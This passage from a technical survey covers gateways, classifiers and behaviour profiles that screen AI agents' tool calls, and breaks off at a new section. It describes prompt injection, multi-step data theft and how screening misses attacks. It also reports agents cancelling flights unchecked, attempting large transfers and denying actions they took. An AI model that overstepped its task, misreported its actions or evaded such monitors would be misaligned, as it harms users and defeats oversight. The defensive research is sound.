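When a required argument is missing or uncertain, the agent should ask the user for it. In *System 1 agents*, the program does this automatically by showing the user a fixed question with the argument's name and the start of its description, then putting the reply into the call. *UniACE* (2026) also accepts an agent that correctly infers the value from context or explains what is missing, and marks down one that goes ahead blindly.

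### Valid calls that still do harm

A call can have the right format and use the values the user gave and still be a mistake, because whether it does harm depends on the situation. Liu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels first, then finds no suitable seat, which leaves the user without a flight. The agent should have checked for a seat before cancelling.

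In one test, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had not. When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had shown the agent what was wrong.

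Hijacked agents and tools with hidden code can also do harm through valid calls, which schema validation doesn't stop. A schema can still limit the damage if the operator uses it as a security policy, for example by capping transfers at an amount the operator sets or derives from past sessions.

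## Screening each call before it runs

A call that matches its tool's schema can still empty a bank account or delete a customer database. Call screening is meant to stop such calls by examining what they would do. The check usually runs in a gateway between the model and the tool.

Most gateways allow, block or hold each call. If the gateway allows the call, the tool runs as usual. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result and can try something else or tell the user. If it holds the call, the agent pauses until a person approves or rejects it. Holding suits actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as deleting a file, but it works only if the person reads the request.

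### What makes a call high-risk

The risk depends first on what the call can read, change, send or spend:

| Effect | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a project's source code | Open a file of passwords |
| Change | Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | Delete rows from a live database |
| Send | Upload code to the team's private repository | Upload the same code to a public one |
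| Spend | Buy something within the agent's budget | Buy something that exceeds it |

The harm a call can do also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers call screening in the company's coding agent, grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because it is fully reversible, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

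The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments, so the tool's name is not enough to judge a call. A database tool, for example, might list customers or delete them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gateway in which a language model classifies each tool from its name, description and schema. On 100 new tools, the model's label for the main action matched the human label 90% of the time. But the gateway doesn't read the arguments of individual calls, so it would treat a call that lists customers the same as one that deletes them.

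People who use agents weigh these risks in roughly the same way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* and found that 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 56.1% would never grant full administrator access. But 61.7% would never let an agent read sensitive data, so read-only access doesn't always mean low risk.

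### How AEGIS screens a call

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source gateway that works with 14 agent frameworks. A small addition to the agent's program sends each call to the gateway and waits for an answer. Suppose an agent is summarising customer feedback, and an instruction hidden in the feedback makes it write a database query that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. AEGIS handles the call as follows:

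1. **Extract the text.** Arguments can contain lists and objects nested inside one another. AEGIS collects every text string down to 32 levels, up to 10,000 strings. If it has to stop early, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. **Match patterns.** It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories. The content of the arguments counts for more than the tool's name, so giving a dangerous tool a harmless name doesn't change the result.
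3. **Apply policy rules.** The operator writes each rule in JSON Schema. One example rule makes a database read-only by rejecting any query that contains words such as "DELETE" or "DROP".
4. **Decide.** AEGIS blocks the call if it breaks a policy rule. If it breaks none but the risk is high or critical, AEGIS holds it. Otherwise, the call goes ahead.
5. **Ask a reviewer about held calls.** The reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for concern, then chooses "Allow" or "Block". The agent can't run tools or call the model while it waits, for up to five minutes.

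AEGIS blocked the query in this example after 6.2 ms. In other examples, it allowed a query for the names and email addresses of US customers and held a command that would have deleted part of a running service. It also held an email containing a customer's social security number. AEGIS records each decision in an audit log.

Yuan and colleagues tested the gateway on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them. The table compares the patterns with the attacks in the test:

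| Category | Patterns | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Database commands hidden in an input (SQL injection) | 7 | 11 |
| File paths that lead outside the permitted folder | 4 | 7 |
| Extra operating-system commands | 4 | 8 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 11 |
| Files that hold passwords or keys | 2 | 6 |
| Large amounts of data going to an outside address | 1 | 2 |
| Personal information | 1 | 0 |
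| Text buried deep in the arguments | handled in step 1 | 3 |

The perfect score mostly shows that the rules work as intended, because Yuan and colleagues chose attacks based on documented techniques and the patterns target the same techniques. The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. Scores can fall sharply on a broader test, as they did for MCP-Guard's pattern detectors.

On 500 harmless calls, AEGIS raised six false alarms (1.2%). At this rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 12. All six were legitimate database queries with "or" in their conditions, such as a search for customers in York or Leeds. Attackers often use "or" to make a database return records it should withhold, so one of AEGIS's patterns matches it. An operator can exempt a particular tool without turning the pattern off everywhere.

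The median delay was 8.3 ms, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 ms. Yuan and colleagues ran the gateway locally, so a gateway elsewhere on the network would add some time. A user would still hardly notice the delay, because the model itself usually takes at least a second to respond.

### Rewriting disguised commands

There are many ways to write the same shell command (a text command to the operating system), and a pattern written for one form can miss another. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) therefore rewrites each command before matching it, for example by decoding encoded characters and replacing variables with their values. It only edits the text and never runs the command. It then checks every version it has produced and keeps the most severe result, so a rewrite can't hide a danger found in another version.

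AgentTrust compares these versions with 42 risk patterns and 170 policy rules. It can allow the call, allow it with a warning, block it or send it for review. For some dangerous commands, it suggests a safer alternative, such as giving fewer people permission to change a folder.

AgentTrust can use a language model to assess unclear cases. The model checks whether the call could expose data or credentials, affect the system or go beyond the task, and whether its effects are reversible. If the model is unavailable, AgentTrust sends the call for review. But it allows any call that matches no rule or pattern, unless an operator changes this default.

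Yang wrote two sets of test scenarios and measured how often the verdict matched the label:

| Test set | Scenarios | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Used while developing the rules | 300 | 95.0% |
| Written after freezing the rules | 630 | 96.7% |

For the second result, when a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The score therefore doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar attacks. Yang discloses this and doesn't claim otherwise. With the added rules, AgentTrust gave the correct verdict for about 93% of the disguised commands.

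These accuracy figures also combine missed attacks with false alarms, so an operator can't tell from them how often either would happen. The rules take a few milliseconds at the median, and the model judge takes longer.

### Choosing between blocking and asking

A gateway can waste people's time by holding too many calls or stop legitimate work by blocking too many. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with a risk score to try to choose the right response. It examines a plan, which can contain several calls, before any of them runs. Nine rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and exceeded budgets. A separate check searches the arguments for credentials, sensitive files and suspicious addresses.

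NEXUS also calculates a risk score from nine features of the plan, including its length, its total cost and whether any step is irreversible. The team calibrated the score so that it approximates the probability that a plan is unsafe. NEXUS then uses the first row of this table that applies:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical problems | Block |
| One critical problem and a risk score of at least 0.75 | Block |
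| One critical problem and a lower risk score | Ask the user |
| A high-severity problem | Ask the user |
| A medium-severity problem | Return the plan for revision |
| No problem but a risk score of at least 0.70 | Ask the user |
| None of the above | Allow |

NEXUS detected unsafe plans with an F1 score of 0.949 on 128 plans that the team generated from templates. The rules alone detected them equally well, but the risk score raised the share of correctly chosen responses from 36.7% to 64.1%.

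NEXUS did worse on tests that matched the rules less closely. Its F1 was 0.861 on 564 records from R-Judge, a public test of agent safety, and 0.881 on 200 plans that the team wrote without using the rules' vocabulary. In the second test, NEXUS stopped or held 16 of the 35 plans that should have run. It blocked 30 of the 71 plans that it should have blocked, asked the user about another 35 and allowed the other six. GPT-4o scored 0.956 on the same 200 plans but took about 1,200 ms per plan, compared with a median of 0.205 ms for NEXUS.

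NEXUS did about as well as flagging plans at random on AgentHarm, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, often using the same tools. Only 50.8% of the plans it flagged were harmful. Hossain and colleagues had left the user's prompt out of the plans, and in AgentHarm the prompt was often the only sign of harm.

### Comparing the call with the user's request

An intent check has a language model judge whether a proposed call fits the user's task. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) makes this the second layer of the Layered Governance Architecture. The other layers are a sandbox, restricted permissions for communication between agents, and a log. If the task is to summarise meeting notes and the agent tries to download and run a program, the model should block the call even if no pattern matches it.

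Ge tested the check on 1,081 calls, including 457 attacks through injected instructions or poisoned documents and 120 malicious plugin calls, which did the requested job but added something harmful. The table shows the results for the English version. The false-positive rates exclude harmless plugin calls. The last two rows show pairs of models in which the second reviews only the calls that the first would block.

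| Judge | Injection attacks caught | Malicious plugin calls caught | False-positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.3% | 83.3% | 29.2% | 497 ms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 80.8% | 37.7% | 723 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.0% | 77.5% | 23.7% | 2,166 ms |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.5% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 1,163 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 94.2% | 12.3% | 1,127 ms |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 92.6% | not tested | 6.7% | 3,001 ms |
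| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 94.7% | not tested | 9.7% | 2,979 ms |

The judges catch most attacks but would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Ge calculates that if one call in 100 were an attack, only 7.3% of the calls GPT-4o-mini blocked would be attacks, rising to 12.3% for the pair that includes GPT-4o-mini. In a test of all four layers on 100 calls, the system caught 96% of attacks and blocked 16% of harmless calls. The median delay was about 980 ms, nearly all of it from the judge.

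GPT-4o-mini also generated the test calls, which may have made them easier for it to judge. On 30 new attacks that Ge wrote to mislead the judges, GPT-4o-mini caught only 50%, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each caught 63%.

All of these judges are small or old by current standards. A more recent system in everyday use, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, raises far fewer false alarms. It allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without a model check. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks shell commands, web requests and other calls that could do more damage. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, because either might mislead it.

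The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the calls that the first would block. Anthropic measured the effect on real calls by its employees, dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, and artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
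|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

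Screening matters more for some agents than others. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired for an independent evaluation, tried prompt injection attacks on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Recent Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without call screening, so auto mode could only reduce the success rate from 0.09% to zero. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automated review reduced the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

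### Do people read what they approve?

Holding a call for a person to review is less safe than it seems, because people often approve dangerous calls. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who were working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

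The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support its decision to make auto mode the default. But the gap is very large, and records of ordinary use show a similar pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything.

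Surveys also suggest that many people approve calls without reading them closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to review the agents' actions much more carefully than other developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Often approving some actions without close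 review was more common among developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%).

Some requests are also hard to judge, however carefully someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

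Users could instead set rules in advance, but this was the least effective of three methods in an experiment by Yan. The 113 participants, none of them professional developers, supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, including seven that went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model, and the third wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group that wrote rules stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed each action and 54% for the model.

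The rules failed mainly because participants used them to postpone the decision. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 required the agent to ask each time. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The people who reviewed every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they had only 18 requests to consider and no other work to do.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission requests and automated review that they could barely inspect or control. Claude Code's auto mode asks a person for help after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

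### What a gateway can't stop

A gateway can screen only the calls that reach it. AEGIS intercepts calls through the agent's own software, so it can't stop a program that contacts a tool directly. It also can't control what a tool's code does after receiving a harmless call, so the malicious weather tool could still copy the password file.

Users also create gaps. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had set it to run any shell command without a permission prompt. Another 43% had approved programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Auto mode ignores these broad approvals, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

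Several calls can also cause harm together even when each looks reasonable alone, as when an agent reads a customer file, compresses it and uploads the result. Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on 95 sessions in which the danger was clear only when earlier steps were taken into account. When NEXUS checked each step separately, it caught none of them. When it also tracked exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions.

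The team wrote all 120 sessions itself, so real ones may be harder. AgentTrust also checks for harmful sequences of calls, but it lists only seven, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. It can catch other harmful sequences only if at least one call looks dangerous by itself.

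## Comparing an agent's calls with its normal behaviour

A list of harmful sequences covers only those someone thought of in advance. A gateway can instead learn which sequences of calls an agent normally makes and block all others. The idea is thirty years old and comes from research on Unix computers.

### Normal behaviour as short sequences

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted to detect break-ins without knowing what form they would take (*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, 1996). They recorded the system calls of programs that run with full control of the computer. A complex program rarely makes the same long series of system calls twice, but they found that the order of calls over short stretches was very consistent.

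Their method slides a window along a harmless trace and records which calls come one, two and three places after each call. Suppose the harmless trace is:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

Here the call right after `open` is either `read` or `getrlimit`, the call two places after it is always `mmap`, and the call three places after it is `mmap` or `close`. Suppose a new trace has `open` instead of `mmap` in fourth place. Four pairs of calls in the new trace never occurred at the same spacing in the harmless one, including an `open` directly after another `open`. A trace of eight calls has 18 pairs that are up to three places apart, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

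The team built a profile of the mail program sendmail from 112 test messages, chosen to cover as many kinds of normal use as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, and hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The next table shows how other traces compared with this profile, using a window of six calls:

| Trace | Mismatch rate |
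|---|---|
| Other programs, such as a web server | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Successful attacks on sendmail | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other in a loop | 1.8% |

Every attack produced some mismatches, but the forwarding loop, a fault rather than an attack, scored higher than one of the successful attacks. A departure from the profile therefore shows only that something unusual happened, and someone still has to find out whether it was harmful. Forrest and colleagues didn't choose a threshold for raising an alarm, so their experiment has no false-positive rate.

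They also deliberately ignored the arguments of system calls. Their profile records that sendmail opened a file but not which file.

### What changes when the events are tool calls

Ignoring arguments weakens detection much more with an agent, because the agent uses the same tool to email a colleague or an attacker. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.64 for detectors trained on call metadata such as tool names and response lengths, and above 0.89 for detectors trained with the content of arguments and responses.

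Agents make calls in a fairly regular order, though in principle that order is also less predictable than a program's. A program's code fixes which system calls can follow which, whereas a language model chooses each tool call afresh. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) sorted the steps in each of twelve public collections of traces into between 6 and 42 kinds. They then built a state machine for each collection, which maps the steps that can follow each step. Knowing the previous step removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy.

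On customer-service tasks, a single state machine could replay the traces of agents running on four models. Cho and colleagues conclude that an agent's tools, tasks and prompts shape its pattern of behaviour more than the model does. But the machine had learned from all four models, so this doesn't show that an operator could switch to a new model and keep the old profile. The team used the machines to predict which tasks would fail (with an AUROC of up to 0.94), not to detect attacks.

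### How Praetor builds a profile

Praetor is a gateway that applies the 1996 idea to tool calls and adds limits on their arguments. As Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, describes it, Praetor builds a profile for one particular agent:

1. **Collect harmless traces.** The operator records the agent doing its normal work, with no attacks present.
2. **Define the states.** A state is the tool the agent has just called, plus up to three tools it called before that. The same tool therefore belongs to different states depending on what came before it.
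3. **Record the transitions.** Whenever one state follows another in a trace, Praetor records the step as permitted.
4. **Learn the argument limits.** For each permitted step, Praetor works out which values the arguments may have.
5. **Remove rare states.** A state that occurs only once or twice gives too little evidence for reliable limits.

The limits in step 4 depend on the kind of argument. For a choice from a fixed set, such as a calendar's name, Praetor allows only values that appear in the traces. For free text, it converts each string into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts a new string if its numbers are close enough to the average of those from the traces. Sensitive text, such as a file path, has to match a known value exactly.

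For a number, Praetor takes the smallest and largest values in the traces and widens the range by a slack factor *ε*, which is normally 5%:

lowest allowed = min − *ε* × |min|

highest allowed = max + *ε* × |max|

If the traces contain refunds from $10 to $50, the lower limit is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the upper limit is 50 + 2.5 = 52.5. Praetor would allow a refund of $52 and block one of $53.

When the agent makes a call, Praetor applies one rule. Let *s* be the current state, *t* the tool in the new call and *p* its arguments. Then

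next(*s*, *t*, *p*) = *s*′, if the profile has a step from *s* to *s*′ using tool *t*, and *p* is within the limits for that step.

If either condition fails, there is no next state and Praetor blocks the call. The agent receives an error message and stays in state *s*, so it can try something else. Praetor also adds the blocked call to a tamper-evident log.

Dang illustrates this with a customer-service agent that has three tools. Suppose that in every harmless trace it reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. Its profile is very small:

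| Calls so far | Current state | Tool allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| None | Start | `read_ticket` |
| `read_ticket` | `read_ticket`, with nothing before it | `write_summary` |
| `read_ticket`, `write_summary` | `write_summary`, after `read_ticket` | `send_email` |

Now a ticket arrives with an injected instruction, and the agent tries to email an outside address right after reading the ticket. The call is valid and the agent is allowed to send email, so a gateway that judges each call separately might let it through. Praetor blocks it because no harmless trace goes directly from `read_ticket` to `send_email`. If the agent had written a summary first, the order would have been normal, and only the limits on the recipient's address could have stopped the email.

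A realistic profile is larger. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools, Praetor used 500 traces to produce a profile with 450 states and 620 transitions. On average, the agent could call only 1.8 of its 15 tools from each state.

### What Praetor stopped

Dang tested Praetor on five scenarios from Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on agents, with 1,000 attempts for each of five kinds of attack in each scenario. Three scenarios had structured work: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. The table shows attack success rates averaged over those three:

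| Kind of attack | No defence | AEGIS | Praetor | Praetor and AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Indirect injection | 78.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Manipulated memory | 72.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| **Average** | **79.0%** | **12.8%** | **2.2%** | **0.8%** |

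Praetor outperformed AEGIS, the gateway that screens calls with patterns and policy rules, mainly at stopping data theft carried out in several steps. The two did equally well against direct injection. Using both lowered the average attack success rate further, since each blocked some attacks that the other allowed.

Praetor did worse in the two scenarios with more open-ended work, where attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. The attack success rate averaged 5.6% over all five scenarios.

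A plain list of permitted tools would have stopped some of the attacks that Praetor blocked in the structured scenarios, without checking the order of calls. In customer service, Praetor blocked 42% of the multi-step theft attempts because they needed a tool that never appeared in the profile. The share was 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system automation, where the agent had 45 tools and an attacker could more often use one that the agent needed.

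The harmless training traces also came from a different public collection, ToolBench. Attacks may be easier to distinguish from normal work when the two come from different sources. Praetor's own author ran AEGIS for this comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

The limits on arguments still matter when the calls come in a normal order. Dang built 1,000 theft attempts that began with ordinary steps, and 14 of them followed an order that the profile permitted. The limits blocked all 14, although with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as 23%. The limits on free text are the weakest, with a reported evasion rate of 18%. When attackers had seen 90% of the harmless training traces, 0.8% of their attempts succeeded.

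Praetor added a median of 2.2 ms to each call for an agent with 10 tools, compared with 8.2 ms for AEGIS. Praetor is fast because it does the slow analysis in advance and only looks up the result when a call arrives.

It also made 2 of 100 harmless tasks fail (2.0%, 95% interval 0.2% to 7.0%). This estimate is imprecise, but the share of failed tasks is a better measure of disruption to users than the share of blocked calls. About two thirds of the wrongly blocked calls belonged to rare but legitimate sequences, and the rest had slightly unusual arguments.

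Praetor tracks three preceding tools as a compromise between these two kinds of error. Dang wrote 200 attacks that start with normal steps and become harmful at the end. All of them succeeded when Praetor tracked only one preceding tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Tracking more than three made little difference to attacks but split the traces among so many states that legitimate steps became too rare to keep. The share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four preceding tools and 7.1% with five.

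### Other ways to describe an agent's behaviour

A profile can record more than order and argument limits. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where each argument came from, and *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) records which inputs normally lead to which actions. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reduces every step to one of four letters, which form a "base sequence", and uses a program called Governor to respond to them.

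| System | Learns from | Method of deciding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetor | Harmless traces | Looks up the call in the profile | Blocks the call |
| Agent-Sentry | Harmless and attacked traces | Trained classifier, then known values, then a language model | Blocks the call |
| TraceAegis | Harmless traces | Checks the order, then the meaning | Flags the trace |
| Governor | Successful and failed tasks | Applies rules to the letters | Gives the agent advice |

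**Agent-Sentry** has the agent report whether each argument in a call came from the user's request, a trusted tool such as the user's contact list, or an untrusted one such as incoming email. Attackers can word an injected instruction in many ways, but the value they want the agent to use usually still has to come from an untrusted source.

A classifier turns this information and the order of calls into 17 numbers and estimates the probability that the call is part of an attack. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above. For probabilities in between, it checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against those in earlier harmless traces and the sources they came from. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

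Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an account number that the agent has never used. The classifier gives an uncertain result because the number comes from an untrusted source, and the list of known values doesn't help because the number isn't on it. The language model can allow the payment because the user asked for it. If the user had asked only for a summary of the file, the same payment would look suspicious.

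Sequeira and Iqbal created a collection of 3,299 harmless and 2,081 attacked traces from seven agents, using 757 tasks and 3,734 rewordings of them. They also tested Agent-Sentry on the tasks of two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

| Version and test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, held-out traces from the new collection | 96.8% | 96.4% |
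| Trained classifier, existing benchmarks not used in training | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Hand-built rules, existing benchmarks not used in training | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Hand-built rules, tested on the same benchmark traces that shaped them | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's summary gives the figures in the last row, which are the least informative about new tasks because the system had already seen every trace in the test. The second row is more worrying for an operator, because the trained version stopped more than a third of harmless runs on unfamiliar tasks. Many of those tasks tell the agent to take all the details from a file, so even a legitimate payment has arguments from an untrusted source. Some of the tasks also used tool sequences absent from the training data.

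On the new collection, the language model alone did about as well as the whole system when its prompt was carefully tuned, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of harmless runs. With an untuned prompt, it blocked only 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of harmless runs. Agent-Sentry used the model for only 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average delay per trace from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. The profile therefore mostly saved time in that test, though it also made the system less dependent on the prompt.

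Agent-Sentry learns from attacks, so it has something of an adversarial profile as well as a normal one. ChainWatch, which King and colleagues list among related systems, is a clearer example of an adversarial profile because it compares sequences of MCP calls with six stages of an attack.

Like Praetor, **TraceAegis** starts with only harmless traces. It first works out which tools depend on others and which can run in either order. In a clinic, for example, an agent has to analyse a patient's symptoms before it contacts any department, but it can contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis uses this structure to split long traces into short units, such as "analyse the symptoms, then contact orthopaedics". A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain means contacting orthopaedics.

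TraceAegis checks a new trace in two stages. If the agent contacts a department before analysing the symptoms, the trace fails the check on order. If it analyses foot pain and then contacts the ear, nose and throat department, the order is normal but the trace fails the check on meaning. TraceAegis flags this whether it results from an attack or a mistake.

Liu and colleagues tested five language models in a simulated clinic and a simulated purchasing department, with and without TraceAegis. The table gives F1 scores for detecting abnormal traces:

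| Model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

The profile helped every model in both settings, and weaker models generally gained the most. Splitting the traces into short units was especially important. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's score in the clinic setting fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the summaries mixed several departments' conditions together.

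Even the best result would mean many false alarms in ordinary use. DeepSeek-V3's scores in the clinic correspond to catching 289 of 300 abnormal traces and flagging about 10 of 300 harmless ones. If one trace in 100 were abnormal, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

The team also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where an internal group attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 traces whose steps were out of order (94.3%). That is encouraging for an agent in real use, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

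**Base sequences** are much simpler. Deng labels each step X for exploring, E for executing, P for planning or V for verifying. An agent that looks through a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests produces X-X-E-V. Among 347 traces from one agent system, tasks that contained the sequence P-X-P succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% overall. Governor checks for patterns of this kind, such as 12 exploring steps in a row, and adds a suggestion to the model's next prompt, but it never blocks a call.

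Twelve of 101 tasks failed before Governor was introduced, and 14 of 246 failed afterwards, so the success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3%. Average token use fell by 44%. Deng didn't assign tasks at random, so the later ones may have been easier. Because there were so few failures, chance could also explain part of the difference in success rates.

One of Governor's original rules stopped tasks that ran for too long. Deng turned the rule off after finding that unusually long tasks were not a sign of trouble, since tasks with more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

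These sequences are useful for studying how agents fail, but they contain too little information to detect most attacks. For example, sending a report to the user's manager and sending it to a thief both appear as E.

### What a reliable profile needs

**The training traces have to be harmless.** If they include an attack, the profile will permit the same attack later. Dang assumes that somebody has verified every trace, and advises against collecting them from live use, where an attacker could gradually introduce harmful behaviour. Running the agent on prepared requests in a closed environment is safer, but real users may do things that those requests don't cover, and Praetor would then block those actions. Forrest and colleagues faced the same choice and used prepared messages instead of real mail.

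There also have to be enough traces. If a legitimate step occurs in at least a fraction *p* of them, the chance that *N* independent traces all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)^*N*. From this, Cho and colleagues derive how many traces are enough to see all *r* legitimate steps with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*:

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) × ln(*r*/*δ*)

For a coding agent with 51 different steps, each occurring in at least 1% of traces, an operator needs (1/0.01) × ln(51/0.05), or about 693 traces, to have a 95% chance of seeing every step. Each of these steps depends only on the one before. A profile like Praetor's, which uses the three preceding tools, has many more steps to learn, some of them much rarer. Dang considers 500 traces a bare minimum and recommends about ten times as many before an operator starts blocking calls. With 5,000 traces, Praetor's failure rate on harmless tasks fell from 2.0%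 to 0.2%, while attack success stayed low at 2.6%.

**The agent's work has to be narrow and stable.** An agent that handles refunds repeats a few sequences of calls, so an attack stands out. A research agent may legitimately search, read, write and send messages in almost any order. Its profile either permits many sequences, which gives an attacker more options, or blocks a lot of useful work. Praetor's higher attack success rate for the research agent fits this explanation, as does Agent-Sentry's poor performance on unfamiliar tasks.

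**Someone has to review changes to the profile.** An agent's work changes even in a narrow job, for instance when the operator adds a tool or rewrites the agent's instructions. To simulate this, Dang replaced 20% of an agent's tools and kept the old profile, and 24.0% of harmless tasks failed. After a person approved 350 new sequences and Praetor added them to the profile, the failure rate fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates the review would take 8.75 hours, at a minute and a half per sequence.

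Praetor adds a blocked call to the profile only after a person has approved it. Letting the profile accept new behaviour automatically would save the operator that work, but the profile would then accept attacks as well. The quality of the profile therefore depends on how carefully reviewers check each call, and they tend to pay less attention as the number of requests grows.

### Harm within the normal pattern

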